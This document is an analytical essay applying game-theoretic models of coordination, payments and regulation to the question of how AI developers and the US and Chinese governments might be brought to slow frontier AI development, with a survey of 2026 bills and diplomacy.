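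The size of a leader's lead limits how long it can wait to see how a rival responds. By Gan's formula, a rival that has the same computing power and relies on its own research would catch up with a leader three months ahead in about 2.6 months, and with one two months ahead in about 1.8. A complete halt of six weeks would use up a lead of about the same length. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them could stop alone for close to the 12 months in Gan's main scenario. Chinese developers are about half a year behind and have less computing power, so an American slowdown could probably last most of a year before they caught up.

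Anthropic's delay is milder than a complete halt because it postpones only one stage of training for one generation of models. Anthropic can also resume in January, which limits its losses if OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep racing. If either of them draws ahead before then, that alone won't show that the delay failed. A better test is whether that company slows down once it has caught up.

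## Which developer to induce to slow

An outside body, such as a government or a group of funders, could cover part of what a developer loses by slowing. If it can't afford to pay every developer, it has to choose among them. The best choice isn't necessarily the largest developer or the one already closest to slowing.

Sákovics and Steiner solve this problem for very many small players divided into groups. In the slowdown version, group g controls a share W_g of the frontier, and each member loses c_g by slowing and gains b_g if the slowdown succeeds. The payer doesn't know the required share θ and publicly announces its payments before anyone decides whether to slow.

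### Optimism as a fixed quantity

The benchmark's uniform belief about turnout no longer holds within each group when the groups have different cutoffs. At the cutoff of the group that is readier to slow, a developer expects the more reluctant group to carry on, so it is pessimistic about turnout. At the reluctant group's cutoff, a developer expects the readier group to slow, so it is optimistic. Sákovics and Steiner prove that the average of these beliefs, weighted by each group's share of the frontier, is always uniform, whatever the payoffs, the cutoffs and the distribution of the errors. They call this the belief constraint.

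The proof subtracts each group's cutoff from its developers' signals, so that every developer slows when its adjusted signal is below zero. If the owner of a randomly chosen small piece of frontier development knew that its adjusted signal was exactly zero, but not which group it belonged to, it would have no idea how that signal ranked. It would therefore consider every turnout equally likely, as in the benchmark. Because nobody has a prior view of θ, the signal would also give it no information about its group, so it would belong to group g with probability W_g. Its uniform belief is therefore the average of the groups' beliefs, weighted by W_g.

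At the critical required share θ*, the slowdown succeeds if turnout is at least θ*, so the average confidence of developers at their cutoffs must be 1 − θ*. A developer at its cutoff is indifferent when its confidence equals its cost ratio, c_g/b_g. Putting the two together gives

θ* = 1 − Σ W_g · c_g/b_g

Sákovics and Steiner compare optimism to a resource in fixed supply. If a payment lets one group slow with less optimism, more is left for the others.

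### Weight divided by benefit

Suppose two groups have equally many members and each controls half of the frontier. Members of the high-benefit group have a cost of 4 and a benefit of 10, and members of the low-benefit group have a cost of 2 and a benefit of 4. Their cost ratios are 0.4 and 0.5, so

θ* = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

Paying each member of the high-benefit group one unit to slow lowers the group's cost ratio to 0.3 and raises θ* by 0.05. The same payment to the low-benefit group lowers that group's ratio to 0.25 and raises θ* by 0.125. One unit is worth the same to every developer, but it offsets a 25-percentage-point drop in confidence when the benefit is 4 and only a 10-point drop when the benefit is 10.

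The payer should therefore rank developers by weight divided by benefit. The best targets have a large effect on others but gain little from the others' slowing. The payer covers the whole cost of slowing for those at the top and works down the list until θ* is high enough. The developers left out are those that respond most strongly when they see others become more likely to slow. To reach a θ* of 0.70, the payer would have to pay each low-benefit member 1.2 or each high-benefit member 3.

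The cost of slowing doesn't affect the ranking. In the example, the high-benefit group is the worse target even though it has the lower cost ratio and so needs less persuading. Size alone doesn't affect the ranking either, because a company with twice the weight and twice the benefit has the same ratio of weight to benefit.

The benefit b counts only what a developer gains by joining a successful slowdown instead of carrying on during it. A company that hopes to overtake the others while they slow therefore has a low b, which makes it a better target. If the high-benefit group could get half of its benefit of 10 by carrying on, one unit of payment would raise θ* by 0.10 instead of 0.05. But if b is below the cost, a payment has no effect until it covers the difference. A developer with a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3 won't join even a slowdown that is sure to succeed until it receives at least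 1.

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower progress, which suggests that both companies would gain a lot from a joint slowdown. If so, they are worse targets for payment than their size implies, and the money would be better spent on a company that expects to gain less.

A payer that can also charge developers for taking part needs no budget. In the example, it could charge each high-benefit member 2 and pay each low-benefit member 2. This would raise the high-benefit cost ratio to 0.6, lower the low-benefit ratio to zero, and raise θ* from 0.55 to 0.70.

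### Paying some developers enough to act alone

These payments make a slowdown more likely but don't guarantee it. A more cautious payer assumes that every developer is pessimistic about whether the others will slow. It can use the divide-and-conquer method mentioned earlier, which pays the first developer enough to slow even if no other does and pays later ones less.

Bernstein and Winter (2010), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, show how to choose the order in which to induce developers to slow. Suppose that slowing costs each of two developers 10. If both slow, A gains 6 from B's slowing and B gains 2 from A's. Paying B the full 10 leaves A needing 4, for a total of 14. Paying A the full 10 leaves B needing 8, for a total of 18. The larger payment should therefore go to B, because A gains more from B's slowing than B gains from A's.

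Shopping malls work this way. A department store attracts customers for the small shops around it but gets few from them. In American data that Bernstein and Winter cite, these anchor stores take up over 58% of mall space but pay only 10% of the rent.

Guaranteeing a joint slowdown can be much more expensive than making it likely. In the earlier example with benefits of 100 and 10 and costs of 30 and 8, the cost ratios add up to 1.1, slightly too much for a joint slowdown under the risk-dominance rule. Paying the low-benefit developer slightly more than 1 would bring the sum below the threshold, whereas the high-benefit developer would need more than 10. Divide and conquer, which guarantees the slowdown, would pay the low-benefit developer all 8.

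Size matters more when each player knows that its own contribution affects success. *Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2019) studies a firm whose project needs an unknown amount of capital, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. One investor has 20 and another has 10, and both could earn 10% elsewhere. The firm pays them a return if the project succeeds and only gives their money back if it fails.

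If the firm secures the large investor first, that investor alone gives the project a two-thirds chance of success, so the investor needs a 15% return. The small investor then needs 10%, and the total cost is 4. If the firm starts with the small investor, who alone gives the project only a one-third chance, it must offer that investor 30%, and the total rises to 5. The large investor therefore gets the better terms. Halac and colleagues prove that this holds for most common distributions of the amount needed.

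They also find that inequality makes the investors cheaper to secure. Two investors with holdings of 15 each would cost 4.5 to secure, while two with holdings of 24 and 6 would cost 3.6. Similarly, a developer with most of the frontier needs less compensation for the risk that nobody joins it, because it supplies most of the required share itself. The result also applies when the firm approaches investors one at a time and none of them will count on later ones joining. The firm should then approach the largest investor first.

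### Paying every developer a part

Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, reaches a different recommendation for a finite number of unequal players. Every player receives a payment, and no payment is large enough to make joining worthwhile whatever the others do. When two developers must both slow, each receives

s = c − b/2

The payment is the cost of slowing minus half the benefit, because a developer at its cutoff believes the other has an even chance of slowing and so expects half the benefit. If k of n developers must slow to produce the benefit b, the expected benefit is (n − k + 1)b/n, and the payment covers the rest of the cost.

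The next table compares the schemes for identical developers with a cost of 6 and a benefit of 10. A real payer would have to offer slightly more than the amounts it lists.

| Scheme | Two developers, both must slow | Five developers, four must slow |
|---|---|---|
| Equal part-payments | 1 each, 2 in total | 2 each, 10 in total |
| Payments to as few as possible | 2 to one of them | 6 to one and 4 to another, 10 in total |
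| Divide and conquer | 6 to one of them | 6 to each of three, 18 in total |
| Divide and conquer, with charges for the last to join | 6 paid and 4 charged, 2 in total | 18 paid and 8 charged, 10 in total |

Three of the four schemes cost the same. Divide and conquer costs more only if the payer can't charge the developers that join last, each of which would gain 4 from a slowdown that the others have already made safe to join. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan 2025) shows more generally that if the players' gains fit a weighted potential, a score like the one described earlier, divide and conquer with charges is optimal for any payer whose prediction is at least as pessimistic as assuming that the players maximise that score. The game with a leader and two followers has no such score, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

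Heijmans attributes the disagreement with Sákovics and Steiner to what the payer knows. In Sákovics and Steiner's model, the payer is sure that joint action is the best outcome and is unsure only how much participation it requires. In Heijmans' model, the payer knows how much participation is required but has to commit before learning what the players would give up, so joint action may turn out to be a mistake.

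Large payments can then induce developers to slow when the cost exceeds the benefit. With five developers and a benefit of 10 to each, the largest payment that avoids this is 6 each. Suppose the payer offers 8 and the cost of slowing is 11. Each developer's remaining cost is 3, below the 4 it expects to gain at its cutoff, so all five slow. The slowdown succeeds, but excluding the payment, each developer loses 1.

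This is a good reason to limit total payments, but a weaker reason to pay every developer. As the errors shrink, any payments that bring two developers' cost ratios down to a sum of 1 lead to the same outcome. The formula c − b/2 gives the payments that make both developers switch at exactly the same signal. Heijmans (2024), in *Equity and Efficiency*, makes the milder claim that a scheme treating everyone equally costs almost the same as the best unequal one when uncertainty is small. So the payer's doubts about whether a slowdown is wise should affect how much it pays more than whom it pays.

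The evidence about AI is uncertain enough for those doubts to matter. A payer could wait for clearer evidence before making an offer, but the offer would then reveal what the payer had learned. Heijmans cites earlier work by Angeletos and others in which revealing information this way makes several outcomes possible again.

### When the developers are large

Sákovics and Steiner leave large players out of their model. With only a few companies, the outcome depends on which combinations of them can reach the required share, and a company's weight is a poor guide to that.

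Suppose the leader has half of the frontier, two followers have a quarter each, and 75% must slow. The leader has a cost of 12 and a benefit of 20, and each follower has a cost of 6 and a benefit of 10. All three cost ratios are 0.6, so the outcome depends on the errors. But the leader and one follower can reach 75% together, and they are sure to slow if their ratios add up to less than 1. The payer can achieve this by giving slightly more than 4 to the leader or slightly more than 2 to one follower. It should pay the follower because that payment is smaller, even though the slowdown can't succeed without the leader. Ranking the developers by weight divided by benefit would make all three equally good targets.

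The same reasoning applies to the five American companies. If 60% must slow, any three of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta are enough, and a slowdown is certain when those four companies' cost ratios add up to less than 2. If 80% must slow, OpenAI and Google DeepMind must both take part, along with any two of the other three. A slowdown is then certain when

t_OpenAI + t_Google DeepMind + ½(t_Anthropic + t_Meta + t_SpaceXAI) < 1

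Suppose the companies' benefits are proportional to their computing power and add up to 100. The table shows how much the payer would have to give a single company to make the slowdown certain. Before any payment, every company's cost ratio is slightly too high for the slowdown to be certain, at 0.52 when 60% must slow and 0.30 when 80% must.

| Company paid | 60% must slow | 80% must slow |
|---|---|---|
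| OpenAI | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | No payment is enough | 1.0 |

SpaceXAI is the cheapest company to pay if 80% must slow, because its participation counts for as much as Anthropic's and its smaller benefit makes it easier to persuade. But if 60% must slow, even paying SpaceXAI's entire cost would not make the slowdown certain. A payer that can't tell which share is closer to the truth would do better to pay one of the other four companies, since paying any of them helps in both cases.

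Safety also benefits developers that don't slow. For such public goods, Chan ranks players only by how little they value the good, regardless of how important their contributions are. When a large developer slows, it produces more safety for everyone, including itself, so its size raises its own gain and its effect on the others in the same proportion. Someone paying developers to slow, and concerned mainly with the shared danger, would therefore start with the developer that cares least about that danger.

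### What the payment could be

A payment can depend on how the slowdown turns out. For the two groups in the earlier example, the table shows how much θ* rises when the payer promises one unit to each member of a group that slows.

| When the payer pays | High-benefit group | Low-benefit group |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever happens | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Only if the slowdown fails | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| Only if the slowdown succeeds | 0.018 | 0.050 |

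A payment made only if the slowdown fails works like insurance, and Sákovics and Steiner analyse bank deposit insurance in the same way. In this example, such a payment has two-thirds of the effect of an unconditional one, and it costs the payer almost nothing if the developers' evidence is precise, because they then rarely join a slowdown that fails. But it works only if developers believe that the insurer would pay. Sákovics and Steiner doubt that, in a crisis of the whole banking system, deposit insurers would pay even the amounts they have promised. Full insurance would also leave a developer with nothing to lose by joining a slowdown that couldn't work.

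A government could provide this insurance through a purchase guarantee. It would promise to buy a certain amount of a company's existing AI services if the company slowed and then lost customers to rivals that had not slowed. If the rivals slowed too, the government would owe nothing.

Legal relief would directly reduce what a developer loses by slowing. One real proposal is the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted, which would remove part of the legal risk of slowing together. A company would gain more from relief from liability for harm its models cause, but that would also weaken its reason to make them safe.

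Help with computing power could be worth the most, because Anthropic has such large contracts for it. A company that slows still has to pay for the capacity it has ordered. A government could take over some of these contracts, or pay for the company to use the capacity for safety research. Offering extra capacity for training later models would be a mistake, because the company could use it to race faster once the slowdown ended.

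Whatever its form, the offer has to be public. In Heijmans' model, a payment to one player works partly by making the others expect that player to join, so they have to know about the payment. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone sees them, but not when they are private and a player that receives an unexpected offer assumes the others' offers haven't changed. A confidential arrangement between a government and one developer would therefore do little to persuade the others to slow.

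The payer also has to know what each company would gain from a joint slowdown, which Sákovics and Steiner assume is public knowledge. In practice, each company knows its own gain better than any government does. If the money goes to those that gain least, each company has a reason to play down its interest in slowing, and a company that has publicly asked for a slowdown has weakened its case for being paid to slow.

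## A government as the first large mover

A government can pay developers to slow down or order them to. It can slow several companies with one decision, whereas a company controls only its own pace. A law is also public, and repealing it takes much longer than restarting a training run, so other developers have more reason to expect the slowdown to last. But a government usually knows less about the danger than the companies it regulates, and acts later.

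### Several developers under one decision

Suppose again that five equal developers share the frontier and four of them must slow. If they decide separately, they slow when their cost ratio t is below 0.40. If a government makes three of them decide as one, this bloc holds 60% of the frontier and needs only one of the other two developers to reach 80%, while those two can't succeed without the bloc. This is the game with a leader and two followers, so the limit on t rises to between 0.50 and 0.67, depending on the errors.

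The merger helps because the three developers no longer have to guess what the others in the bloc will do. An antitrust waiver that let them agree on a common pace, and hold one another to it, would have the same effect without the government making the decision for them. In either case, the bloc's cost ratio is its total cost divided by its total benefit. If three companies with equal benefits have ratios of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, the bloc's ratio is 0.43, so the two willing companies bring in the reluctant one.

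The next table gives the limit on t for different numbers of developers under government control, when four of the five must slow. In the last column, a law makes the government-controlled developers slow whatever their evidence shows, and the limit applies to the rest.

| Developers the government controls | They decide as one | A law slows them for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40–0.50 | 0.67 |
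| 3 | 0.50–0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

If all five developers had to slow, the limit would be 0.20 if they acted separately, 0.33 if three formed a bloc and 0.50 if a law covered three.

When four must slow, even a badly informed bloc of three, with a limit of 0.50, does better than separate developers.

A government may also count the public's safety as part of the benefit of slowing, which could make the bloc's cost ratio far lower than any company's. Slowing is certain when the ratios of the bloc and an outsider add up to less than 1, so if the bloc's ratio is 0.1, outsiders slow at any ratio below 0.9.

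A government could instead unite the companies to race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls this scenario a US National Project and describes its risk as unacceptable. In it, the government tries to build advanced AI first and then control its development worldwide. If three of the five developers joined such a project, at most 40% of the frontier could slow, so a slowdown that required 80% could not succeed.

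### A law that slows some developers for certain

If a law slows three of the five companies, either of the other two can complete the slowdown by joining. Each gains 1 − t by doing so, so both join whenever the cost ratio t is below 1. They have to believe that the law will hold, but they don't have to trust the government's judgment of the danger. If the government is wrong and no slowdown is worthwhile, the other two can see this from their own evidence and carry on, while the three companies under the law slow down for no benefit.

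A government that does nothing hinders a slowdown less than a large company that carries on. In the earlier game with many small developers and a cost ratio of 0.4, a poorly informed company with 30% of the frontier lowers θ* from 0.60 to 0.42 if the others see it carry on. A government that could regulate the same 30% but passes no law leaves those developers free to slow down on their own, so θ* stays at 0.60. If it passes the law, θ* rises to 0.72. Companies that expect a law may still wait for it before slowing down, since it would slow their rivals too.

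These figures assume that the two outside developers don't gain by overtaking the three companies under the law. If overtaking is worth more to them than the 1 − t they get by joining, each would rather let the other complete the slowdown. A law makes this problem worse because the three companies can't speed up again when a rival catches up. An agency that could tighten or relax the limit would keep some ability to respond, but outsiders would then be less sure that the limit would last.

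Another difficulty is that passing a law could speed up development until the law takes effect. A company that slows down during that period gives up a position that the law might otherwise have preserved.

Governments can also tax developers that refuse to slow. *The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) studies a choice between fossil fuels and a renewable technology that gets cheaper as more players adopt it. The players are adopters of the technology, not states. A policymaker promises to pay each adopter the difference between its actual cost and the cost it would face if everyone adopted. Each player can then adopt without worrying about whether the others will, and once they all do, the policymaker owes nothing.

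In another version of the scheme, the players that don't adopt pay for the promise. For example, if five developers would each gain 10 when at least four slow, but only three do, the two that carry on pay 6 each and the three that slow receive 4 each. The total paid equals the total received however many slow, and slowing is each developer's best choice at any cost below 8, whatever the others do. Without the scheme, the developers slow only at costs below 4. A group of funders couldn't run this scheme because it can't tax anyone, and no government can easily tax another country's developers.

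### An official lender in a debt crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the closest case of an official large player that economists have studied with a global game. *International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* (Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini, 2006) models a country that has borrowed short-term from many foreign investors. If too many of them refuse to renew their loans, the country has to sell long-term investments at a loss and may default on debts it could otherwise have paid. Each investor therefore wants to renew if the others do. The IMF has limited funds and its own imperfect information about whether the country is sound.

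Even limited IMF support makes more investors willing to lend in any given state of the economy, an effect known as catalytic finance. The effect grows with the size of the support and the precision of the IMF's information, just as a large developer's effect on others grows with its size and the precision of its information.

However, the IMF's money comes on top of private lending, while a large developer's share is already part of the frontier. The counterpart for AI would be a government that adds something to the slowdown, perhaps safety research that lowers the required share by an amount g. Suppose there are very many small developers, and the government provides this help only if it expects the slowdown to succeed. If it is much better informed than the developers,

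θ* = 1 − t + g

and if it is much worse informed,

θ* = 1 − t + (1 − t)g

With t = 0.4 and g = 0.1, θ* rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in the first case and to 0.66 in the second. A large developer with 10% of the frontier would raise it to 0.64 at most. If the required share is 0.65, all developers would slow with the government's help, but none would without it.

Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini find that such lending can make a country more willing to adopt painful reforms, because reforms achieve little if investors are likely to leave anyway. The usual objection is moral hazard, meaning that a country that expects a rescue has less reason to reform. Suppose that avoiding a crisis is worth 10 to the country and reforms cost 1. Without support, reforms might raise the chance of avoiding a crisis from 10% to 15%, a gain worth only 0.5. With limited support, they might raise it from 30% to 60%, a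 gain worth 3. But if support is so generous that the chance is 95% with or without reforms, the country has no reason to reform.

A company that expects the government to arrange a slowdown in an emergency might neglect its own safety work, but a company that expects the race to continue whatever it does also has little reason to prepare for slowing down. The government would reduce the first problem by making its help depend on what companies have already done, such as letting in outside evaluators. The comparison with IMF lending is less useful for laws, since the IMF offers loans to countries that want them and can't order private investors to stay.

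### American bills and the White House

In mid-September 2026, a federal law on the pace of AI seemed unlikely. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. Donald Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

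By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Blocking releases, and limiting how fast capabilities or the inputs to development grow |
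| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requiring approval before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly amount to a slowdown as the model defines it. A company that can't release a system may still use it internally to build the next one, so blocking releases reduces the company's income but doesn't necessarily slow its development. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit the pace of development directly and require a set level of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Placing evaluators inside companies would also narrow the gap between what the government knows and what the companies know.

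The bill's main weakness is its timetable, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, which could partly make up for the delay.

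The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The administration has become less hostile to oversight than Trump's September post implied. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Neither step limits how fast developers train new models.

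### China and the international calls

Within two days, China's government rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the commerce ministry's hostile response. Amodei's essay had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Chinese readers therefore saw the case for slowing down alongside a plan for keeping China behind.

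The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. At their September summit, they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, which has little to do with the pace of development.

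China's public language about the danger has changed more than its policy. Four days before Trump's remark, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down. Chinese companies openly discuss self-improving AI, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

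Other international efforts have not produced a commitment to slow down. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Earlier that month, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but The Next Web's report mentions no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The absence of the US and Chinese governments matters more than the number of countries that joined, because those two governments have authority over nearly all frontier developers.

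### Would one state's slowing bring in another?

If frontier computing power is split between the United States and China in the same proportion as their total capacity, about seven to one, American developers hold about 88% of it. An American law covering all of them could alone meet any required share up to 88%. China would then share the safety benefit whether or not it slowed, and would join only if it preferred a joint slowdown to catching up. At higher required shares, the slowdown would fail without China. If China would then gain nothing by overtaking, it would join at any cost ratio below 1. So in this simple model, China has a stronger reason to join when its participation is essential. In reality, it might want to overtake even if the danger remained.

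Barnett and Scher leave open how many countries would have to join a halt, and on what timescale. The answer depends partly on how quickly Chinese developers could advance without new American work to learn from. In the two-country scenario described earlier, most of the follower's early progress comes from copying or learning from the leader. An American slowdown could therefore delay Chinese development for a while even if Beijing refused to slow down.

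There are also reasons to expect a political response. In September, many people in China saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to protect America's lead. A law that actually held back American companies would weaken that suspicion, because it would put the lead at risk. Chinese officials could cite *Qiushi*'s warning to justify a change of policy, and the two governments could discuss the evidence through the new incident channel. If China holds back mainly because it doubts that the United States would ever slow down, a binding law would remove that doubt, which a speech by a company's chief executive can't do.

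But China may want to overtake the United States more than it wants reassurance. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In their two-state model, a laggard that is far enough behind races even when the leader pauses. Distrust makes the problem harder. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports analysts' view that it is an obstacle the two countries must overcome before it is too late.

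US chip controls slow China's research, which lets American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead. But they also support Beijing's view that the United States wants to keep China behind, which gives China little reason to join a slowdown. Controls that applied equally to both countries would avoid this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" that works by restricting access to computing power. Chips could enforce a limit on the size of training runs or stop working without a current licence, while a global registry tracked where they went. Inspectors could then check whether both countries were slowing down as promised, without relying on either government's word.

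Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, especially changes to the chips, aren't ready to use. A fixed ceiling would also weaken as algorithms became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then after two years the ceiling would allow systems that would have needed four times the permitted computing power when it was set. Regulators would have to keep lowering it, and both countries would have to accept each revision.

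Neither government has yet imposed a general limit on the pace of its frontier developers, so there is no response from the other to observe. An American law seems more likely to slow China's progress at first than to win its agreement. Agreement would be more plausible if the law came with an offer to relax the chip controls in return for verified limits on Chinese training. But relaxing the controls too early would help China catch up if the agreement failed.

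China could also move first. It has about 12% of the combined frontier, so it would add little to a slowdown, but it could change the American debate. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, has argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A Chinese slowdown that American inspectors could verify would remove much of that advantage, and with it one of the main American arguments for racing.
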